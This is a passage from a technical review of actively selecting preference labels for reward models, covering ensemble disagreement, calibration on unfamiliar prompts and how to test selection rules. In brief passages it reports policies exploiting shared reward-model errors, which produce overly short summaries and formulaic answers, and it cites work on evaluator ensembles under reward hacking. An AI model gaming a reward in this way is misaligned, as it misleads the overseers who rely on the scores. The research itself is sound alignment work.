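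The rule discards a prompt if the policy's responses are all equally good or equally bad, but also if the reward model cannot distinguish them. If the five responses in the example answered a tax question, a reward model that has not learned to judge tax answers might give them all the same score. The rule would then skip the prompt on which a label would correct the model most. BALD could detect the problem if the members of an ensemble disagreed, but preference variance uses only one reward model's scores.

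The rule works reasonably well on familiar prompts. Guo and colleagues trained separate policies on the highest-variance half of each dataset, the lowest-variance half and a random half. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
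| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The gain was larger on Chatbot Arena, which consists of real conversations, possibly because a messier collection contains more prompts that are not worth labelling. But the reward model used to measure the variance was also used to select the best and worst response to each prompt for training, so high-variance prompts came with more clearly separated pairs. The gain could be due to the pairs as much as to the prompts.

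Another experiment avoided this by using the preference labels that came with UltraFeedback. A policy trained on the tenth of prompts with the highest variance reached an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for one trained on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues did not test a random tenth, so it remains unclear how much of the saving came from the selection rule. They also needed a trained reward model to select prompts, and the saving does not include the labels used to train it. The model's size mattered little, since models with one and three billion parameters also selected useful prompts.

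Entropy and preference variance both miss prompts on which the policy gives the same wrong answer every time. If it always recommends the same unsafe dose of a medicine, its responses have low entropy and almost identical scores, so neither rule selects the prompt. Labelling the prompt would not help much anyway, since a labeller could only choose between two responses with the same mistake. The developer first has to obtain a better answer, from a person or another model, and then ask a labeller to compare it with the policy's answer.

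### Prompts unlike those already selected

A rule can also ignore uncertainty and simply spread labels across the pool. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, use a method called k-centre selection. It looks for a set S of k items that minimises

max over items i in the pool of [distance from i to the nearest item in S].

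Finding the best set of prompts takes too long, so the program builds a set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt furthest from those already selected. The largest distance from any prompt to its nearest selected prompt is then at most twice the smallest possible for a set of that size.

If 9,999 prompts lie between 0 and 2 on a line and one more lies at 10, k-centre selection picks the prompt at 10 second, whichever ordinary prompt it starts from. The design-matrix score treated the odd prompt similarly, but it would keep selecting the distant prompt here, whereas k-centre selection takes it only once because its distance to the selected set is then zero. A single label costs little, but labellers disagree often enough that one label for a rare type of prompt could easily train the reward model toward the wrong preference.

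K-centre selection mostly leaves out common prompts. Thousands of similar requests for cover letters may sit so close together that one or two labelled prompts cover them all, even if a reward model needs many labels to learn the difference between a good letter and an adequate one. Garbled text gets selected early because it is far from everything else. The rule uses no target distribution beyond the pool, so its selections depend heavily on what the developer removes from the pool beforehand.

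Chen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on about 3,000 examples, write four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. These were on-policy queries, meaning that the responses came from the model being trained. GPT then scored a selected few of the responses from 0 to 5, so the labels were scores for single responses instead of preferences between two. A second model, trained to imitate those scores, judged the remaining responses. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a DPO training pair.

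The researchers compared random selection with two versions of k-centre selection, one that measured distances between prompts and one that also used the responses. The table shows how many percentage points each benchmark score changed after DPO training. MMLU is a set of exam questions, which the model answered with or without five worked examples.

| Benchmark | Labels | Random | Diverse prompts | Diverse prompts and responses |
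|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.54 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.24 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +0.73 |
| MMLU, five examples | 400 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −0.04 |
| MMLU, five examples | 1,700 | +1.00 | +1.26 | +1.38 |
| MMLU, five examples | 4,800 | +1.20 | +1.54 | +1.54 |
| MMLU, no examples | 400 | +0.19 | +0.02 | +0.31 |
| MMLU, no examples | 1,700 | +0.10 | +0.54 | −0.07 |
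| MMLU, no examples | 4,800 | −0.23 | +0.45 | +0.22 |

Diverse selection usually helped a little on MMLU once there were enough labels, but made no clear difference on AlpacaEval 2. Most differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.7 points. On MMLU with five examples, diverse selection beat random selection only when the initial fine-tuning had gone well. After the weakest of the three initial runs, it did about the same or worse. Training on diverse examples also didn't reduce the error on held-out scores for the model that imitated GPT's scores, so it is unclear where the improvement came from.

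A further test by the same researchers comes closer to testing unfamiliar prompts, though it used random selection throughout. They held the judging model's training data at about 1,500 scored responses and had it judge responses to a growing number of prompts that GPT had not scored. Results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU with five examples kept improving until the model judged about nine times as many prompts as GPT had. Results on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems less related to the training prompts, got worse as unscored prompts were added. They improved only when the prompts used for DPO overlapped more with those GPT had scored, and the gain was then more than half a point.

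Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains on BBH came mainly from GPT's feedback, and the other gains from the judging model's ability to extend that feedback. The drop in GSM8K scores that Ji and colleagues saw at their lowest threshold fits this pattern, because a model supplied most of the labels there too. In both cases, the benchmarks closest to the training prompts did not show the loss.

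## How reward models behave on unfamiliar prompts, and whether uncertainty gives warning

The losses on BBH and GSM8K were in policies, which can get worse for reasons unrelated to their reward models. A more direct test is to train a reward model on one collection of preference labels and measure how often it agrees with the labellers of another. Researchers have mostly run this test with labels that were not actively selected, so the results give a baseline for how much less reliable a reward model can become on unfamiliar prompts. A rule that selects by uncertainty can reduce this loss of reliability only if its uncertainty estimate rises where accuracy falls.

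### Accuracy on other datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* mainly studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from true preference labels and then labels data for a larger one. The researchers used six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each reward model on every dataset in its category. They also trained the larger model directly on true labels, which is closest to ordinary practice. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained directly on true labels, using Llama 3.1 8B.

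| Trained on | Same dataset | Other datasets in the category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | Anthropic Helpful 61.0%, UltraFeedback 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 67.8%, UltraFeedback 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | HelpSteer3 71.3%, Anthropic Helpful 64.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6%, RAIL 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | Anthropic Harmless 64.9%, RAIL 81.2% |
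| RAIL | 91.1% | Anthropic Harmless 70.2%, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. Of that drop, 11.7 points reflect the difference between the training and test datasets. The other 6.7 reflect a harder or noisier test set, since even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% there.

Reward models trained on a different dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the test dataset, across 24 combinations that include a second model family, Qwen3. The gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In four combinations, the models trained on a different dataset scored no lower. For example, on PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on RAIL beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by seven points. Replacing the true labels with a small model's labels lowered scores by about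 one more point on average, so the change of dataset mattered much more than label quality.

These losses come from several changes at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and its preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56. People compared the responses in Anthropic's data, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback on several qualities. Some of the loss may therefore come from disagreement about what makes an answer better, which more labels of the original kind would not remove. A developer could lose less if users start asking about new subjects but the labellers and instructions stay the same.

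In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO. They trained both kinds on three datasets, using three base models, and tested each on its own dataset and five others.

| Type of reward | Average accuracy, same dataset | Average accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
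| Separate reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The separate model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52.4% of the experiments on familiar data, which is close to chance, but in 95.2% of those on other datasets. This matters for selection because *ActiveDPO* and the threshold method both calculate their scores from the implicit reward. A test on familiar data would not show that those scores become less reliable on other datasets.

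The averages combine very different results. With Gemma 2B as the base, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, slightly above the 74.1% of a model trained on Arena. But the Arena model scored 54.2% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, 16 points below a model trained on that data. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it got 89.6% of the easy chat comparisons right but only 37.7% of the safety comparisons. Guessing would have scored 50%, so on safety it scored the wrong answer higher more often than chance would. This is probably because Arena's voters favoured answers that did what the user asked, whereas the correct answer in many safety comparisons is a refusal.

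### New prompts and new responses

Lin and colleagues also ran two tests, one changing only the prompts and the other only the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write the responses. The separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in both tests.

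*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of changing prompts and changing responses. The researchers took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model with no calibration error would be right on 80% of the comparisons for which its confidence is 80%.

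| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and did not harm calibration, while translating the responses lowered accuracy by more than six points and left the model badly overconfident. The researchers then inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to control the size of the change. When responses were lightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model's confidence was most misleading on responses that still looked fairly normal. When responses were heavily damaged, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original English.

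Accuracy fell surprisingly little even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words, so the model was probably judging the summaries with little regard to the text they summarised. That works when one summary is simply better written, but it fails when the prompt determines which response is better, as it does for a question about the safe dose of a medicine. Unfamiliar prompts may therefore be a bigger problem than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

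LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the changes from the scores alone. Their measure was

−log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Given one translated example and one English example, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time when the responses were translated and 63% when the prompts were. Guessing would give 50%. The measure has a weakness that may help to explain the poor result for prompts. Adding 10 to both scores lowers it by 10 but doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so training does little to control the quantity that is supposed to reveal an unfamiliar prompt.

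### When the ordinary answer is the wrong one

The most varied tests are in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023). They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first of each pair and tested it on the second. The main experiments used LLaMA 30B.

The reward model often handled even extreme changes well. After training only on comparisons of Python programs, it chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. This was 87% of the accuracy the same language model could reach with training on history questions. A selection rule that never chose a history prompt would have done little harm here.

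The same models failed on datasets designed to expose particular mistakes. If a prompt contained an instruction and then an offer of $100 for disobeying it, they often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers even when the instructions were to give inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the extreme changes but, on average, no better on these datasets.

Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model's choices with those of a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable under an untuned language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples, but with the correct labels on only 66%. The cause is uncertain, because a reward model starts with a random final layer and so has no built-in bias toward predictable text. The researchers suggest that training may draw on features that were common in the language model's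 original training text, such as the manner of a helpful person, but they describe their evidence as weak.

If they are right, whether a prompt type can safely go without labels depends on what kind of answer is correct, as well as on its subject. The history questions were far from Python in subject, but their correct answers were also the ordinary ones. An instruction to give a wrong answer can mislead the reward model even when the subject is familiar.

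The fine-tuned reward model's confidence was also unreliable on the 15 hardest pairs, with a calibration error of 0.37, where zero is perfect. The researchers chose these pairs because models did badly on them. The error is a root-mean-square average, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages for the translated summaries.

### Whether disagreement follows error

Uncertainty-based selection needs more than good average calibration. A reward model that assigns 65% confidence to every comparison and is right on 65% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which comparisons it got wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to provide this information.

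In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this with human labels on Reddit summaries. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own random final layer and random weighting of the labels. They then trained the whole network. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one a selection rule ranked highest, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule favored the comparison with the largest variance between members' predictions, another favored the one with the prediction closest to 50%, and the third used a form of Thompson sampling.

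None of the three did significantly better than random selection, either on other Reddit summaries or on news summaries, which were absent from the training data. Melo and colleagues later needed fewer labels on the same data, including on the news summaries, but they combined disagreement with a reward for variety. The news test also left little room for improvement. With all the training labels, Gleave and Irving's largest model scored 64.8% on Reddit and 65.9% on news, and its calibration also carried over well to news.

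To find out why selection had failed, the researchers needed the true probability of each label. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions and compared the ensembles' disagreement with their error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members, where disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

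A rough estimate of the effect on selection assumes that error and disagreement both follow bell curves. Choosing the most uncertain of 16 comparisons would then find one whose error is about 0.6 standard deviations above average, whereas a perfect uncertainty estimate would find one about 1.8 above. Most of the possible benefit is lost, even before allowing for comparisons on which labellers are divided.

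Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members are too alike because they share a pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes that model only slightly, so it needs few labels but leaves the members similar. They also note that summarisation is a narrow task on which random selection may be hard to beat, so selecting by disagreement could be more useful on a broader mix of prompts.

### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

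Suppose the true reward gap for a comparison is g, and ensemble member k predicts

g + c + e_k,

where c is an error that all members share and e_k is that member's own error. If the members' own errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error of the average of K members is

c² + s²/K.

Disagreement among ensemble members reflects only s, the spread of their individual errors. Suppose the true reward gap g is −1, the shared error c is 2, and s is 0.5. Most members then predict gaps between 0.5 and 1.5, and the average prediction gives the worse response a 73% chance of winning. The BALD score is only about 0.02 nats out of a possible 0.69, so a rule that selects comparisons by BALD would skip this one. The expected squared error is 4.05 with five members and 4.00 with a hundred. Adding members makes the average prediction steadier, but it doesn't make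 that average much more accurate or the disagreement more informative.

Ensemble members can share an error that comes from the pretrained model or from the labeled data. If the pretrained model represents a legal question as an ordinary request for writing, every member starts with that representation. If the labeled data includes no legal questions, training each member on a different subset doesn't help, because every subset lacks them.

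Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated these influences by pretraining the same language model five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each set of 25 had almost equal accuracy on familiar data. For example, the reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

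The models differed much more when choosing the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, and they scored one another's top choices higher than models from other runs did. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model would therefore give less warning about the responses its members overrate.

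Ensembles with different pretraining seeds led to better policies than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, but their reward models still shared errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, because every reward model in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores. All the reward models had been trained on the same preference data. Pretraining several language models is also far too expensive for most teams.

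Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that models with different architectures and developers still make many of the same mistakes. It also cites a proof that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. For example, three judges could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, they never all fail together. If either one or all three are wrong on each question, they all fail together on a quarter of the questions. A team would need correct labels to tell these cases apart.

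Even when models share many errors, their disagreement can still give warning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so at least one model was right in about nine in ten of the vote's failures. Disagreement could therefore have shown where to ask a person, even when the vote was wrong. These were separate language models, though, and an ensemble of small scoring layers on one shared network would probably disagree less.

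### Newer uncertainty estimates

Research since then has improved how developers measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the common methods in a single framework. Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β scales the width. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The researchers measure how often a model is both confident and wrong, which is much more relevant to selecting data than average calibration is.

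They found that the size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. They thought most earlier work, which had started from generic pretrained models, would have done better with models already tuned to judge responses. Such a model has been trained on more kinds of comparison, so fewer prompts should be unfamiliar to it. But ensemble members built from it would also share that earlier preference data, including its mistakes. A developer could check for this by calculating the rate of confident errors separately for rare types of prompt.

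Separate intervals can also exaggerate uncertainty. If one ensemble member scores two responses 3 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 5, both predict the same preference, but the intervals for the two responses overlap when β is 1. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues both limit this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the problem could return on unfamiliar ones. The model would then look too uncertain, which is a safer mistake for a selection rule than looking too certain.

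*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) takes a different approach, training the reward model to output its confidence directly. The model's input includes a few labelled comparisons as examples of the preferences it should follow. Adding more of these examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8% without retraining. This could help a developer who has just noticed a new type of request and can label a handful of examples.

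The confidence output is less promising as an alarm. Hong and colleagues prove that, for each training comparison, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

α₀ + β₀ + N/λ,

where N is the number of examples in the input, λ is a constant, and α₀ and β₀ describe the model's assumptions before it sees any evidence. With the values they use for those assumptions, and λ set to 1, the best confidence is 3 with one example and 18 with sixteen. It depends on how many examples the input contains, and nothing in the formula measures how familiar the prompt is. The network might still give lower confidence to strange prompts, but the loss does not directly train it to do so.

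Better uncertainty estimates would also be useful beyond data selection. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Like selection, this would miss any case where the reward model is confidently wrong.

### When a gap shows in the score

A reward model that lacks labels for certain responses sometimes gives them scores that are too close together. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's scores for pairs of responses as a policy trained against it. At successive stages, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. The gap between the two scores shrank during training until most pairs had nearly equal scores. The researchers concluded that the reward model could no longer distinguish the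 new responses. The smaller gaps may be partly accurate, since a trained policy often writes responses that are more alike. Either way, a rule that requests labels for pairs with small gaps would select these pairs.

Their remedy uses only the original preference labels to adjust the reward model so that its scores for new responses are further apart. Policies trained with it improved for three or four rounds, according to both human and GPT-4 judges. But if pairs are chosen for labelling because their score gaps are small, the wider gaps would make these new pairs less likely to be picked, although nobody has labelled them.

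That experiment used familiar prompts with new responses. On unfamiliar prompts, the warning can take several forms or be absent. Suppose labellers would prefer the first response 90% of the time on some new type of prompt. An ensemble of four reward models trained without labels for this type could make any of the predictions below.

| Case | Members' predictions that the first response wins | BALD | Rule that would request a label |
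|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 bits | Disagreement or small gap |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Small gap only |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | Neither |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | Neither |

In case D the missing labels do no harm, as when training on Python carried over to history. Shared errors can produce case C, for example on an instruction whose correct answer is unusual. Both selection rules treat C and D alike, because in both cases the members agree on a clear winner.

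A rule based on features can still find case C if the features set the prompt apart at least slightly. In the earlier example with nine labels along one direction, a legal comparison scored 0.34 and an ordinary one 0.32. After 999 such labels, the scores would be 0.14 and 0.03, so a rule that ranks candidates would put the legal comparison far ahead. But a rule with a fixed threshold of 0.2 would not request a label for the legal comparison, because the 990 extra labels on other subjects would have lowered its score below the threshold.

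C and D are easy to tell apart once someone asks a labeller to compare the two responses. D predicts a 90% chance that the labeller will prefer the first response and C predicts 5%, so two or three labels would usually reveal the error.

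## Testing active selection against random selection

A few labels can be enough to show that a reward model is wrong about a kind of prompt, but the model might have made the same mistake if its training data had been selected at random. Testing whether active selection caused the mistake requires training reward models on actively and randomly selected data, keeping everything else the same, and reporting results separately for common and unfamiliar prompts.

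### Two arms and three test sets

Suppose researchers sort a large pool of prompts by type, remove a few types, and thin out some others until each of these makes up about 1% of the pool. They then run two arms with the same pool, candidate responses, starting model, labellers and number of labels. One arm draws its comparisons at random, and the other ranks them with the selection rule. The researchers repeat both arms from the first selected batch with several random seeds, because early choices affect later ones.

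They then test every reward model on three sets of prompts: a random sample of current usage, the rare types in the pool, and the withheld types. Accuracy will probably fall on the withheld types in both arms, since neither had any labels for them, so only the difference between the arms can be attributed to the selection rule. The same labellers should judge all three sets under the same instructions. Otherwise the test would mix the effects of new prompts with those of new labelling rules, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does.

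If the selection rule relies on an existing reward model, the researchers would need to check that model's training data for labels on the withheld types of prompt. They should also count every label the method uses, including those used to choose its settings.

The labelling budget also affects the result. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) warns that with very few labels a model may have learned too little to choose well, while with very many, active selection becomes as inefficient as random selection. It also points out that real pools are usually unbalanced, which favours active selection, so a test on an artificially balanced pool could miss the method's main benefit. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) recommends repeating the comparison with different budgets and model designs, training the model as carefully on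 randomly selected data as on actively selected data, and checking whether the selected data also help other models.

A comparison of active and random selection at equal label budgets is incomplete, because developers adopt active selection to buy fewer labels. The invented results below show why a third reward model is useful.

| Selection | Labels | Current usage | Rare types | Withheld types |
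|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 74% | 66% | 64% |
| Active | 10,000 | 76% | 69% | 65% |
| Active | 6,000 | 74% | 67% | 61% |

With 10,000 labels each, active selection is more accurate than random selection on both current usage and the withheld prompt types. But a developer who wants to save money will stop active selection at 6,000 labels, where it matches the accuracy of random selection with 10,000 on current usage. On the withheld types, it is then three points less accurate, perhaps because 6,000 labels cover fewer prompts. A comparison at equal budgets would not show this loss.

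### Why test items need a random draw

Test labels cost as much as training labels, which is a reason to select test items actively too, but doing so can distort the results. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Active Testing* that the items a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so a test made up of them overstates the model's errors. The distortion is larger for overconfident models and does far more harm in testing than in training.

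Testing only on the most uncertain comparisons can make the worse selection method look better. Suppose 80% of comparisons are easy and 20% are hard. The model trained on randomly selected data gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, or 82% overall. The model trained on actively selected data gets 84% and 60% right, or 79.2% overall. The most uncertain comparisons would probably be hard ones, so the second model would appear to lead by ten points even though it is nearly three points behind overall. Such a test would also leave out comparisons on which a model is confidently wrong, which are the mistakes that uncertainty-based selection is most likely to leave uncorrected.

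Weighting the test items can correct the bias if their sampling probabilities are known. If a program draws half the test items from the hard comparisons, it has drawn them at two and a half times their natural rate, so each should count for 0.4 of an item and each easy one for 1.6. The weighted accuracies are then 82% and 79.2% again. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) develops a version of this weighting for items drawn one at a time without replacement, and Kossen and colleagues use it to estimate a model's error more precisely than a random test with the same number of labels. The correction requires every item to have some chance of selection, so it cannot repair a test that always takes the highest-ranked items.

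The simplest safe design is to fix the number of test items for each prompt type in advance and draw them at random within each type. This gives rare types enough items, and weighting each type's accuracy by its share of usage gives the overall accuracy.

The mix of test items can decide which method appears better, even when those items weren't actively selected. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), a study of robot movements, used a varied subset of movements as its test set. It explains that a very large test set would consist mostly of uninteresting movements, which were also common in the training data, so random selection would look as good as active selection or better. Both tests are valid, but they measure performance on different mixes. Separate scores for common and rare types would show both results.

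*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the response pairs on which two reward models disagree most, then checks which model is right. This ranks reward models efficiently, but the results do not establish how accurate either model is on the prompts that users send.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose one arm's true accuracy is 75% and the other's is 72%. The usual formula for the number of test items is

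n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²,

where d is the difference to detect, here 0.03, and v is the variance that one item contributes to the difference. The two constants give a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If each arm has its own test items, v is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.389, and n is about 3,400 per arm. The common shortcut of using the 75% variance for both arms gives about 3,300.

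Both reward models can judge the same items, however, and many of those items will be easy for both or hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each item. In his example, with graded scores and a correlation of 0.5 between models, 969 shared questions are enough to detect a difference of three points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that v is usually close to the variance of a single model's score.

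| Design | v | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each arm | 0.389 | 3,400 per arm |
| Same items, Wang's rule of thumb | 0.188 | 1,640 in total |
| Same items, models choose differently on 10% | 0.099 | 860 in total |

The researchers could reduce the number of labels further by running both reward models on 1,640 random comparisons and labeling only those where the models choose different responses. Each comparison has only two responses, so when the models choose the same one, they are either both right or both wrong, and the difference in their accuracy doesn't change. Under Wang's rule of thumb, the models would differ on about 19% of the comparisons, which would require 310 labels. This method measures the difference in accuracy but not either model's own accuracy. With several training runs per arm, all the models will agree on fewer comparisons, so more will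 need labels.

These figures apply to each prompt type separately. A random test of 1,640 comparisons would contain only about 16 from a type that makes up 1% of usage, far too few to detect a three-point fall. Under the same rule of thumb, detecting a ten-point fall takes only about 150 shared comparisons.

Several comparisons on one prompt also give less information than the same number on different prompts. If the results for pairs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, using six pairs per prompt doubles the variance of the estimate, so a test needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision. On one reading benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that ignoring the groups gave a standard error a third of its correct size.

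More test items cannot remove the differences between training runs. Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data with five random seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six categories of comparison. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 points for the average score and 3.6 points for the safety score. By the same formula, detecting a three-point fall would take about three runs per arm for the average and about 23 for safety. Wang notes that repeated runs on the same questions, in turn, do not capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

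### Choosing one pair for every prompt

The broadest comparison of selection rules for preference data comes from ActiveUltraFeedback, a system built by Melikidze and colleagues. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For every prompt, each selection rule chose one pair of responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The rules therefore covered the same prompts and differed only in the responses they chose.

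The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy on each set of labels. They trained the policy with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, general helpfulness and avoiding common falsehoods. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the policy tests. It also shows the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the preferred and rejected responses.

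| Rule | Reward model | Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.100 | +0.137 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

DeltaQwen is a fixed recipe that needs no judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treats the larger model's response as the better one.

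Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, infomax ties with random selection, double Thompson sampling is worse, and DRTS and DeltaUCB are better. But their repeated runs weaken the evidence that DRTS and DeltaUCB are better. Over five seeds, DRTS gained an average of 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 random selection gained in its single run. DeltaUCB's score in the main table is about five standard deviations above its five-seed average, which is too far to attribute to chance. The repeated runs may have used different settings, since the researchers tuned each active rule once for training policies and once for training reward models.

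That tuning gave the active rules an advantage. The researchers chose reward-model settings by their scores on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark used for the results. The grid for each active rule had 12 combinations of settings, while random selection had none of these settings to tune. Even if the settings made no real difference, the best of 12 runs would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Given the variation in the five-seed runs, that is a lead of 0.02 to 0.04 by chance alone. However, infomax and double Thompson sampling had the same advantage, and neither clearly beat random selection.

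The selection rules also had a head start not reflected in the label count. They used an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, which the researchers chose because it was already good at judging responses.

Results on other prompt collections make the case for DeltaUCB somewhat stronger. The table gives gains on RewardBench 2.

| Prompts | Number | Random | Infomax | Double Thompson | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
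|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.224 | 0.312 | 0.339 | 0.100 |
| Skywork | 80,000 | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.129 |
| Both of these | 140,000 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.309 | 0.292 | 0.153 |
| Tulu 3 | 272,000 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.243 | 0.348 | 0.383 | 0.085 |

DeltaUCB beats random selection on all four, though twice by only 0.023. DRTS beats random selection on three. DeltaUCB probably has a small real advantage, but its size is uncertain, and the third collection is not independent of the first two.

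The results differ more between prompt sets than between most of the selection rules. Random selection's gain ranged from 0.223 with the Skywork prompts to 0.360 with the Tulu 3 prompts, a difference of 0.137, while DeltaUCB's largest lead over random selection was 0.061. Part of the difference is explained by Tulu 3 having many more prompts, and therefore many more labels. But Skywork has more prompts than UltraFeedback and gave a worse result, and adding its 80,000 prompts to UltraFeedback's did not help. The choice of prompts to label may therefore matter more than the choice of responses. Melikidze and colleagues leave the selection of prompts to future work.

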